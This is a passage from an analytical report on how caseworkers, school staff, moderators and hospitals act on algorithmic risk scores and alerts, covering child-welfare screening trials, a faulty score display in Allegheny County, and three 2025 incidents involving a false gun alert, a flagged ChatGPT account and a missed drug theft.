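The researchers also found no significant association between higher scores and more investigations. This is weak evidence that caseworkers rarely reconsidered because of the score, although the researchers take it as confirmation. Given the margin of error, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could have been between about a seventh and three times the odds at a score of 1. An association wouldn't have proved that the score influenced caseworkers, because they and the model both use family history and could agree without either affecting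 the other. The transcripts are better evidence, though they come from one county soon after the score was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts don't show what later happened to the children, so we can't tell from them whether the teams were right to keep to their own judgments.

### Better outcomes without following the score

Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children, named in 2,832 reports, in a randomised trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five, led by at least one supervisor, decided which reports to investigate, and screened in about 30% of the children. The researchers assigned whole households to have a visible score or not, and kept each family in its group if someone reported it again.

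For families in the score group, the screen listed a score for every child in the household and displayed the highest most prominently. The probability of removal was in the bottom-left corner: less than 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. Workers knew what went into the model but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. Consulting the score was voluntary, and the notes show that teams did so in at least 73% of cases. As in Douglas County, they appear to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20, even though the probability of removal more than triples between 15 and 20.

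Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3.4 fewer per hundred children. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% reduction. The newer estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. The evidence is slightly stronger for the researchers' "harm index", which combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them.

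The score didn't lead to more investigations, either overall or among high-scoring children. In both groups, high-scoring children were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones. If the researchers had looked only at agreement between decisions and scores, they would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

With the score available, the teams chose different children to investigate. Among children whose reports they screened out, later harm was lower than in the control group, though this result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The agency hadn't investigated these children, so the most likely reason is that the teams had become better at recognising who could safely be left alone. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children the teams sent to them, compared with 6% in the control group. The investigators weren't told the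 scores as part of their work, so the scores are unlikely to have made them look harder.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score could help even people who didn't follow it, because it summarised a family's history, which is tedious to do by hand, and so freed the team to think about what had changed. The meeting notes provide some evidence for this. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

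For 11% of the children in the score group, workers tried to open the score and found it temporarily unavailable. These children did no better than the control group, which suggests that the number mattered and not just the act of looking for it. But there were few of these children, and the researchers don't rule out that the score worked as a general reminder to think about family history.

The action-threshold formula may help explain why high scores didn't attract more investigations, because under it a high probability justifies acting only if acting does some good. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and many had open cases. Another visit may have done little for them. A child with a score of 6 and a parent who has just started drinking again could benefit more from one.

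The size of the injury result is harder to accept, and the real effect is probably smaller than 21%. Since the number of investigations didn't rise, the gain has to come largely from investigating some children in place of others. Suppose the score changed the decision for ten children in every hundred, so that five gained an investigation and five lost one. Each new investigation would then have to prevent about 0.7 of an injury admission to account for the whole fall. This is possible, because a few children in the trial went to hospital repeatedly, but it is a lot to expect from one decision.

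Low scores seem to have influenced decisions about Black children in particular. When teams did not see the score, they were far more likely to send Black children with below-average predicted risk for investigation than other children with similar scores. The gap almost disappeared when teams saw the score. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain, but it suggests that a score can also help a team decide not to investigate a family.

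### Supervisors in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, saw an algorithmic risk score alongside the standard case records.

These supervisors did respond to high scores. When they had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. People also made fewer maltreatment reports about the children afterwards. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

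The drop in later reports is encouraging, but foster placements could explain part of it, because they separate children from the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might otherwise have reported. Placing more high-scoring children in foster care also makes any score that predicts removal look more accurate, whether or not those children were in greater danger. Grimon and Mills used hospital admissions, which are less affected by both problems.

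### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

In a large county in the western United States, a software limitation allowed a natural comparison between teams that met in the morning and teams that met in the afternoon, because from December 2021 only the morning teams could display a score. Each team consisted of a supervisor or administrator, who led it, and up to three caseworkers, and had an hour to review up to four referrals. The dashboard showed a score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". Teams could screen a referral out, send it for a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive family assessment.

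Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report small effects. With the score available, teams screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the ones they accepted to the gentler track. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time.

This is the least secure of the studies. The abstract describes a comparison of mornings with afternoons both before and after the score was introduced, which would have accounted for any permanent difference between the sessions. But according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. One table links use of the score to fewer repeat reports within two years,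 but another links it to more. Rhema Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so she has an interest in how such tools perform.

The effect may have faded because workers stopped paying attention or because the model became less accurate. Staff signed up for sessions according to their schedules, so the same person could work both mornings and afternoons. Workers may also have learned from the score which reports were less worrying and applied this in the afternoons too. If so, the gap between morning and afternoon would shrink while the score's influence grew.

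Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports scored just below and just above each colour boundary, where the underlying risk is nearly the same. Most boundaries made no difference, but when the label changed from orange to red, teams were more likely to screen the report in and to choose a formal investigation. Similarly, caseworkers in Douglas County paid attention to extreme scores and dismissed those in the middle. The orange-to-red finding deserves a better test, but if it holds up, whoever set that boundary influenced which families were investigated.

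### Whether a high score should require an investigation

Studies differ on how much freedom teams should have. Haim and Vaithianathan find that the score predicts removal better than the teams' decisions do. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk reports by default unless the team gives reasons not to, similar to the fixed responses hospitals use for deteriorating patients.

The prediction test can misjudge teams, whose job is not to predict removal. If a team prevents a removal by sending an investigator early enough, the test counts its decision as a bad forecast. Grimon and Mills measured later harm instead and reached a different answer. Among children who scored 20 but whose reports the team screened out, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above when teams could see the score. The remaining overrides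 therefore mostly involved children who came to little extra harm, and requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have achieved much less than it would have before teams had the score.

They also estimated what would have happened if the software had chosen the 30% of children to investigate by score alone. Even with assumptions that favoured the software, its results were no better than those of the teams that had the score, though the difference was too small to show which did better. No team in the trial followed such a rule, so the comparison is hypothetical, but it is some evidence against treating every override as a sign of too little trust in the score.

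### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between the studies.

| Place | Who used the score | What the screen showed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Caseworker teams, after a first assessment | Score on a dial, chart of removal rates | Two changed decisions in the transcripts |
| Large Colorado county | Teams led by supervisors, before deliberating | Each child's score, removal probability in a corner | Less harm, no more investigations |
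| Northampton County | Supervisors | Risk score alongside case records | More placements and services at the highest risk |
| Large western county | Teams led by supervisors, in the morning | Score, colour and risk label | Small effects that faded |

Supervisors might respond to a score more than caseworkers do, because they answer for the whole caseload and can move staff and services to the highest-risk cases. Northampton fits this explanation, but the western county doesn't, since a supervisor usually led its teams too. The kind of decision may matter more than the rank of the person making it. At screening, the law often determines what a team must do with an allegation, whatever the score. Supervisors deciding how closely to examine a case, or which services to offer, probably have more freedom to act on the score.

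Experience probably matters too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined a child-abuse hotline and found that newer workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers, who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a report for investigation, even when cases had similar scores and other features. This doesn't show which group used the scores better. Newer workers may follow the score to make up for inexperience, and senior workers may depart from it because they know something useful or because of older habits.

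The timing of the score seems to better explain the contrast between the two Colorado counties. Douglas County's teams saw the score after they had discussed a report and taken a position, so a surprising number challenged a decision they had already defended to one another. In Grimon and Mills's trial, someone read the allegation aloud, a team member opened the score, and then the group deliberated. The score could influence which questions people asked, and the notes suggest that it did. Showing the score late preserves an independent judgement and reveals exactly when the score changes someone's mind, but this is of little use if people won't change their minds. None of these trials randomly varied the timing, so this explanation is a plausible guess that a county could test cheaply.

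Teams in both places had the new allegation and the model didn't, so this extra information can't explain the contrast between them. It does help explain why so few people followed the score anywhere. Most of what the model used was also in records that the team could read. One Douglas caseworker remarked that a referral with 29 earlier reports was bound to score high. For someone who has already taken those reports into account, a score of 20 adds little. The model can still help by weighing the records more consistently than a tired team would, or by making a caseworker look again at a history she had skimmed.

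The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because both describe changes in a small share of cases. If the transcripts contained about 100 scored reports, two changed decisions would be 2%. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score reduced the share of children with the very worst hospital records from about 1.5% to 0.6%, or roughly one child in every 110. A tool that changed very few decisions could still be worth having if they were the right ones, but 207 transcripts are unlikely to show whether they were. The full trial in Douglas County couldn't show this either. The pandemic disrupted it, and because the county randomised teams by the day, a family could be in the control group for one report and have a visible score for the next. According to Grimon and Mills, this left the trial with too little statistical power to detect effects on the children's later outcomes.

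## Allegheny County: what staff did when the displayed score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers compare decisions made with correct and incorrect scores, whereas the Colorado trials compared decisions made with and without a score. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For more than a year, the tool often showed the wrong score to the staff who decided which families to investigate, and nobody had told them about the fault.

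### What staff saw

A call screener in Allegheny takes a report of suspected abuse or neglect, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of sexual abuse, so the tool matters mainly for the rest, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the screener's work takes 30 to 60 minutes per report and a supervisor makes the final decision. Staff had to run the tool before that decision but didn't have to follow it.

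For each child, the first version predicted the risk that a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The software turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with 20 for the top twentieth of predicted risk. Staff saw a picture of a thermometer with a single number, the highest score for any child in the report on either prediction. A 17 could therefore mean a high risk of removal or a high risk of another report, and staff couldn't tell which. The screen gave no reasons for the score, and the model did not use the new allegation.

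If any child's removal score reached 18, a "mandatory screen-in" flag also appeared. Despite the name, staff could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls the flag a default and reports that staff followed it 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018.

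### Zeros in place of records

The main fault was that some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". The model could therefore treat a parent with several earlier child-protection cases as having none. The county's FAQ describes a programming mistake that would have this effect. Some of the code searched the tables of finished records while the details of a new call were still in temporary tables. The county also admits that its early quality checks were inadequate and that the design should have included an automatic warning about unusual data.

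De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from stored data and compared them with the ones the system had displayed. "Correct score" below means the recalculated one. This simplifies slightly, because records can change after a call, for instance when staff identify a different adult as the suspected abuser. The two scores can then differ even though the system made no error, and no screener could have foreseen the difference.

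The 2020 paper covers 11,802 reports. A follow-up with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, uses a somewhat different selection, with 12,680 reports from before the tool arrived and 10,946 from between August 2016 and December 2017. In the second group, only 22% of the displayed scores exactly matched the correct ones, while 53% were too low and 24% too high. Most of the errors were small. Fogliato and colleagues report that 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

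The errors did more damage to the flags:

| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the reports that should have had a flag lacked one, but only 41 had a flag by mistake. The fault is therefore a good test of what people do when an alert fails to appear, but it produced too few false alerts to show much about how people respond to them.

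### Decisions on the wrongly scored calls

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated high-risk reports about as often as they did when the flag appeared. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

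Some of what looked like defiance of the tool was probably a reaction to these errors. In its FAQ, the county says staff investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest scores, and cites this as evidence that they weren't afraid to disagree with the tool. But according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff investigated very few of the reports whose correct score was that low.

The investigations suggest that staff had good reason to disagree with many of the low scores. In the 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators couldn't see the scores, so the scores didn't influence them directly. But the investigators worked for the same agency as the staff, and their decision to offer services is another professional judgement rather than a measure of whether a child was safe. There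 is no such check on the families staff screened out.

### Catching an error or ignoring the score

These results don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. A screener who never looked at the displayed score and relied only on the call and the family's file could produce the same pattern. Among reports displaying a 13, families whose correct score was 18 would tend to have worse files, so she would investigate them more often. Her decisions would then follow the correct score more closely than the displayed one, even though she hadn't noticed any errors.

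Fogliato and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the displayed score by comparing reports that should have shown the same score, allowing for the type of allegation, the time of year and the screener. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for under-scored reports as for correctly scored ones, whereas false reassurance from low scores would have reduced them. A falsely low score can hardly make staff keener to investigate, so the under-scored families must have differed in some way that the correct score doesn't capture. The researchers accept that the fault was not random. It replaced entries with zeros, so it probably lowered scores most for families with long records, whose files also gave staff the most cause for concern.

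This rules out the possibility that staff simply obeyed the score. It doesn't rule out a weaker influence, because staff might have investigated even more of these families if the scores had been right. The same analysis provides weak evidence of this. Among reports that should have had a flag and whose scores were too low, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower if the flag was missing than if it still appeared, a difference of about four percentage points at the study's rates. The reports that lost their flags may also have had larger scoring errors, so the missing flag may not explain all of this small difference.

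The tool did affect which reports staff investigated. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of the reports whose correct score called for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. There was no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016. Oddly, the 77% rate held whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that when the flag was missing, the displayed scores were mostly still high, or that the tool's arrival had made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If the second explanation is right, the tool changed decisions partly by changing staff habits, and those habits gave some protection when its scores were wrong.

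By contrast, the 41 false flags suggest some over-trust in the score. Staff were more likely to investigate these reports than similar reports without a flag, with odds about 2.4 times as high, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 57%, because staff may have seen that the wrongly flagged families were less worrying than the correctly flagged ones and still investigated more of them than they would have without the flag. These cases are the only evidence here on false alarms, but with so few of them the estimate is very uncertain, and it does not meet the strict standard of significance the researchers had set. The extra investigations may also have had little to do with belief in the score, because screeners needed approval to disagree with a flag.

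### How staff could resist a wrong score

Staff had the caller's account, which the model never used, and could open the family's records themselves. For example, a father might have six earlier reports against him, but the model finds none and the screen displays an 11. A screener who reads the file would see all six and recommend an investigation. She could do this without knowing that the 11 is wrong, as long as she gave the file more weight than the score. Many staff had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

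The rule against counting evidence twice would have seriously misled this screener, because it works only if the software has used the evidence. She would have assumed that the score of 11 already reflected the father's history, and left the six reports out of her own judgement. A line such as "earlier reports found: 0" would have revealed the fault to anyone with the file open. The researchers add that displaying the inputs might also have discouraged staff from opening the file. Experiments on explanations have tested which effect is stronger.

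Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, included two surveys of call screeners. More than 60% said they rarely or never searched the records further after a high score. Some had already done their searches, which is a good reason, but others made the risky assumption that a search was unnecessary because the score was based on the same data.

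The surveys also show that screeners had noticed the errors. Nearly three quarters occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% frequently did. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people, so the 11% was probably two people. Screeners responded by telling a supervisor, checking the data or contacting the technology staff. Some of their suspicions may have concerned an earlier problem with duplicate identity numbers, which the county fixed in November 2016. Others may have been disagreements with a correct score. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers in Colorado explained away surprising scores by finding fault with the software. In Allegheny the software really was at fault, so the same habit would have helped to limit the harm from wrong scores, even though it also leads staff to dismiss correct ones.

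### Workers' theories and the pressure to agree

In the surveys, 94% of screeners said they understood what the score predicted, but only half were confident that it could assess risk. Their main theory was that the tool relied on outdated information and didn't account for a family getting help and improving. This was a reasonable account of a model built on old records, but it would have led them to expect scores that were too high, whereas the fault mostly made scores too low.

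For *Improving Human–AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed hotline staff and watched them work. The staff had learned little about how the model worked, so they formed their own theories of its strengths and limitations and used these to decide when to rely on it. They also saw that the model predicted events up to two years away, while they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. Some felt pressure from the organisation to agree with the score.

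Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, drew on interviews and four years of decisions. They estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. In their own sample, Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points, compared with 15 if the tool had decided alone. Both studies compare workers' decisions with a policy the county never used, and a smaller gap doesn't show that each decision was right.

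The county's rules help explain why staff felt pressure. Agreeing with a flag took no extra effort, while overriding it required a written justification, which the county then reviewed. In its FAQ, the county calls these rules "nudges", intended to stop the score from having too much power. But it also complains that they produced little extra agreement, and says it was considering a stronger approach. It attributes many overrides to reports about older children, whose problems didn't seem like abuse or neglect to staff. Hospital data showed that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. That supports the model's ranking, but doesn't show that a child-protection investigation would have helped a sixteen-year-old who was skipping school, and the county suggests other kinds of support.

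In November 2018 the county replaced the model with a second version, which predicts only removal from home. At the staff's request, the new version also takes the current allegation into account. The county had left the allegation out because screeners could judge it themselves, but added it because including it increased their confidence in the score. A screener who overrides a low score because of what the caller said may now be counting the allegation twice, whereas before she was adding information the model didn't have.

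### Official reviews and present status

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a second evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford University. The evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points overall, with an increase for high-risk children and a decrease for low-risk ones. Removals from home after an investigation fell. The later period includes the first year of the pandemic, and the county changed other policies too, so the evaluation can't isolate the tool's effect. It also doesn't cover how staff handled wrong scores.

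The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concludes in a research review that screeners use the algorithm "with caution" and that the algorithm has reduced racial disparities. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the racial gap in investigations during the tool's first 17 months. Both findings could be correct, because the department's review draws on other methods and, in the Stanford evaluation, a later version of the model.

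Associated Press' *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that federal civil rights lawyers were examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities, after several people filed complaints in autumn 2022. The Justice Department does not appear to have published a conclusion. PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, described the inquiry in July 2026 as still open and without public findings, but this is a newsletter critical of such tools, not an official record.

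The tool remains in use. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years". In its introduction to the research review (2024), the department describes the score more exactly, as the estimated probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

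## Three incidents: a false gun alert, a flagged chatbot account and a silent drug monitor

Allegheny's call screeners could check a score against the caller's account and the family's file, and a supervisor made the final decision. In three incidents from 2025, it was less clear who should act and on what evidence. Of the three systems involved, only a gun detector at a Maryland school is known to have produced a number, a confidence rating attached to a picture. Software at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged an account for staff to review. A drug monitor at a Tennessee hospital raised no alarm.

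### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County use Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff look at a suspect image first and forward it if they think it could show a gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the Department of School Safety then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police if they validate it. Principals and other staff get the same messages, but only "for awareness purposes". The Baltimore Banner reports that recipients get an image, a short video and the camera's location.

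On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old with a bag of crisps was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The times below come from the school system, except the dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a county police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
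| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7.21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises what the students allege happened next. At least six police cars arrived, and many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four students kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun. No court has ruled on the allegations.

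The complaint also says the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. It is unclear whether this figure appeared on anyone's phone, or what it measured. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. According to the resulting report, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The 90% figure is therefore very unlikely to have been a calibrated probability that the student had a gun, unless this alert was very unusual.

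The lawsuit cites this figure as showing that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That claim is slightly too strong, because an alert about a police officer's own pistol would be correct even though it wouldn't need a police response. Still, probably only a very small share of the alerts were correct. The students' lawyer puts the number of false alerts at 12 a day across the county.

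A system with such a poor record can still be worth having if the first response is to look at a picture. At two minutes each, 12 alerts would take 24 minutes of a reviewer's day, which is little time for a chance of catching a real gun early. Sending armed officers to a group of teenagers is justified only at a much higher probability that the gun is real. The school system's procedure accounted for this difference by putting a human check between the alert and the police, and at Kenwood the check worked. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes the superintendent as saying that the program "did what it was supposed to do". The alert reached the police anyway, because the principal had another way to contact them.

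### Why the principal called

The principal told investigators that she hadn't known about the cancellation. She opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the Inspector General's report, someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. She said she saw it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

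The students' lawyers instead say, in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that she overrode the cancellation, and one of them asks whether she had the authority to do so. If she knew about the cancellation, she put her own view of a blurry object above that of three people whose job was to assess it; if not, she acted on information that was 11 minutes out of date. IBTimes UK, summarizing the complaint, reports only that she did not acknowledge the cancellation notice, which is compatible with both accounts.

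Her doubts also seem not to have reached the officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal messaged the resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes later, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit alleges that the responding officers had the picture too, but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Others in their department already knew that the alert was false. Ten of the 15 people who received it worked for the police, and a police sergeant had helped to cancel it.

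According to the Inspector General, the school system said it had trained administrators in person before it switched Omnilert on, but it had no attendance records to prove this. UA.News reports that the principal had received no training on the system. The Inspector General recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system accepted the recommendations and has told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials.

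An explanation of why the software had flagged the image would have done little to help the principal. Two conflicting explanations emerged later. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the Inspector General's report attributes the alert to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand. She couldn't have learned from either whether he had a gun, and she could already see the picture. The words "cancelled at 7.06" above the video would probably have been enough.

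The Inspector General found no sign of racial bias in the software, which analyzes objects, not the people holding them. The student's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

### The flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge attack

DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

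Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI banned her account. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referring the account to law enforcement.

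The letter gives no score or probability, so this was a flag rather than a probability alert. The reviewers could also assess what the user had written, which was better evidence than a number. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on company sources, that the chats described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered doing so. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, as a police spokesman confirms in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

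The Standard quotes OpenAI's threshold as requiring a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", but O'Leary's letter has "and" instead of "or". A believable plan for an attack next year would meet only the "or" version. Both versions concern the kind of evidence in the chats and don't specify how likely an attack must be.

A threshold based on probability could give a very different answer. Suppose one in a thousand of the accounts that worry reviewers this much belongs to a future attacker. The real figure isn't public, and perhaps nobody knows it. By the action-threshold formula, a referral is then justified if its benefit in a real case is more than 999 times the harm of a needless one. When several lives are at stake, that could be true even if the police stopped only some of the attacks and the chats contained no date or target.

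The formula also implies that for each real attacker reported under such a policy, OpenAI would give the police the private conversations of 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress. Armed officers might visit some of them, and others who needed help might stop writing about their thoughts. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so even a rare kind of conversation could produce more referrals than the police could examine properly. These are reasons for a high threshold, but they don't show that it had to require signs of an imminent attack.

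### How OpenAI changed its threshold

According to O'Leary, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

The letter dates the work with experts on the criteria to "several months" before 26 February 2026, so it may have begun before the attack. If so, there may have been a time when OpenAI would have referred this account to the police under the new criteria, but nobody looked at it again. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts OpenAI banned under the old threshold. An organisation that lowers its threshold for action has reason to reopen the cases it recently decided not to act on, starting with those its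 staff found hardest.

The ban did not stop the attacker from using a second account. OpenAI had software for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered hers only after the police named her. It then gave that account to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag possible violence.

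Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In April 2026, families sued the company for negligence. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they claim it should have reported an account that it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If that was the label on the account, reviewers would have to explain why the planning wasn't credible and imminent. A court may eventually see the chats, which are the best evidence on whether the reviewers applied the threshold correctly.

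### Missing fentanyl at Erlanger

In the third incident, nobody received an alert. Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, uses Sentri7, a program that compares drug cabinet records with patients' charts and flags signs that an employee may be stealing drugs. It tracks about 60 such signs, and hospital staff are supposed to investigate what it flags. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* reconstructs the case from an order of the Tennessee Board of Nursing.

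A nurse anaesthetist admitted that in March 2025 he began taking fentanyl left over from operations. He used it once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around 30 June, co-workers noticed him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed on duty. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him. It then audited his records for the four months and found about five instances in which Sentri7, the drug-monitoring software, had not flagged missing drugs. The board says the software should also have flagged other mismatches the audit found between the drugs he had taken out and those he had recorded as waste.

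The board's order says that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital, but gives no details. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells the software, said in an interview that it has no such phase, because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a hospital's past data at the start. She spoke generally and did not discuss Erlanger. The company declined to answer questions about the case but said it remained "confident in our software". Erlanger declined to comment.

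Terri Vidals, who runs a consultancy on drug theft, wondered whether the hospital had made a mistake in using the software, since leftover drugs are among the first things such software should check. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist responsible for drug security at Johns Hopkins, offered another explanation. In his experience, these programs work well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating theatres, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. Without a public technical report, it's impossible to tell whether the cause was a software fault, a bad set-up or a known weakness.

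The software may have been unable to detect some of the thefts. The nurse's account probably implies at least 20 thefts, but the audit found only about five instances of missing drugs that Sentri7 hadn't flagged, along with an unstated number of other mismatches. If a nurse takes out 100 micrograms, gives the patient 50, records the other 50 as thrown away and keeps them, a simple comparison of records would find nothing wrong, though the program might still detect that he records more waste than his colleagues.

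A gun detector can also fail to raise an alert when a gun is present. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also had Omnilert. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor is suing the company, whose chief executive said that the gun had not been visible to the cameras. If he is right, a principal could have inferred from the lack of an alert only that no camera had a clear view of a gun, not that nobody in the building had one.

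The main evidence that Sentri7 catches drug thieves is a 2022 study whose lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. In the study, the software searched two years of records from ten hospitals for 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. It found them all, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. This is a good result, but a program that missed one such nurse in eight would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 22. The study also couldn't include thieves whom nobody had caught, who may be the hardest for software to detect too.

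People in laboratory experiments compensated for an alarm that missed faults by watching the gauges more closely. Hospital staff can do the same only if they find out that the software has missed thefts, and they can't learn that from a theft nobody discovers. Hospitals don't have to tell anyone when such software fails, so one hospital can't easily learn from another's experience either. Erlanger could have checked for missed thefts by auditing a few randomly chosen staff each month, whether or not Sentri7 had flagged them. Instead, the hospital depended on colleagues who recognised the signs of drug use and reported them. Nothing in the order suggests that the lack of an alert made them hesitate.

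### Judging the responses without hindsight

Neither the principal nor OpenAI's staff knew how things would turn out, which is easy to forget when blaming her for calling the police about a bag of crisps or them for not reporting a future killer. If the Kenwood student had been holding a real gun and the three reviewers had mistaken it for a snack, the principal's call might have saved lives, and people would have praised her for it. She would still have made the call on the same evidence, without finding out what the reviewers had decided.

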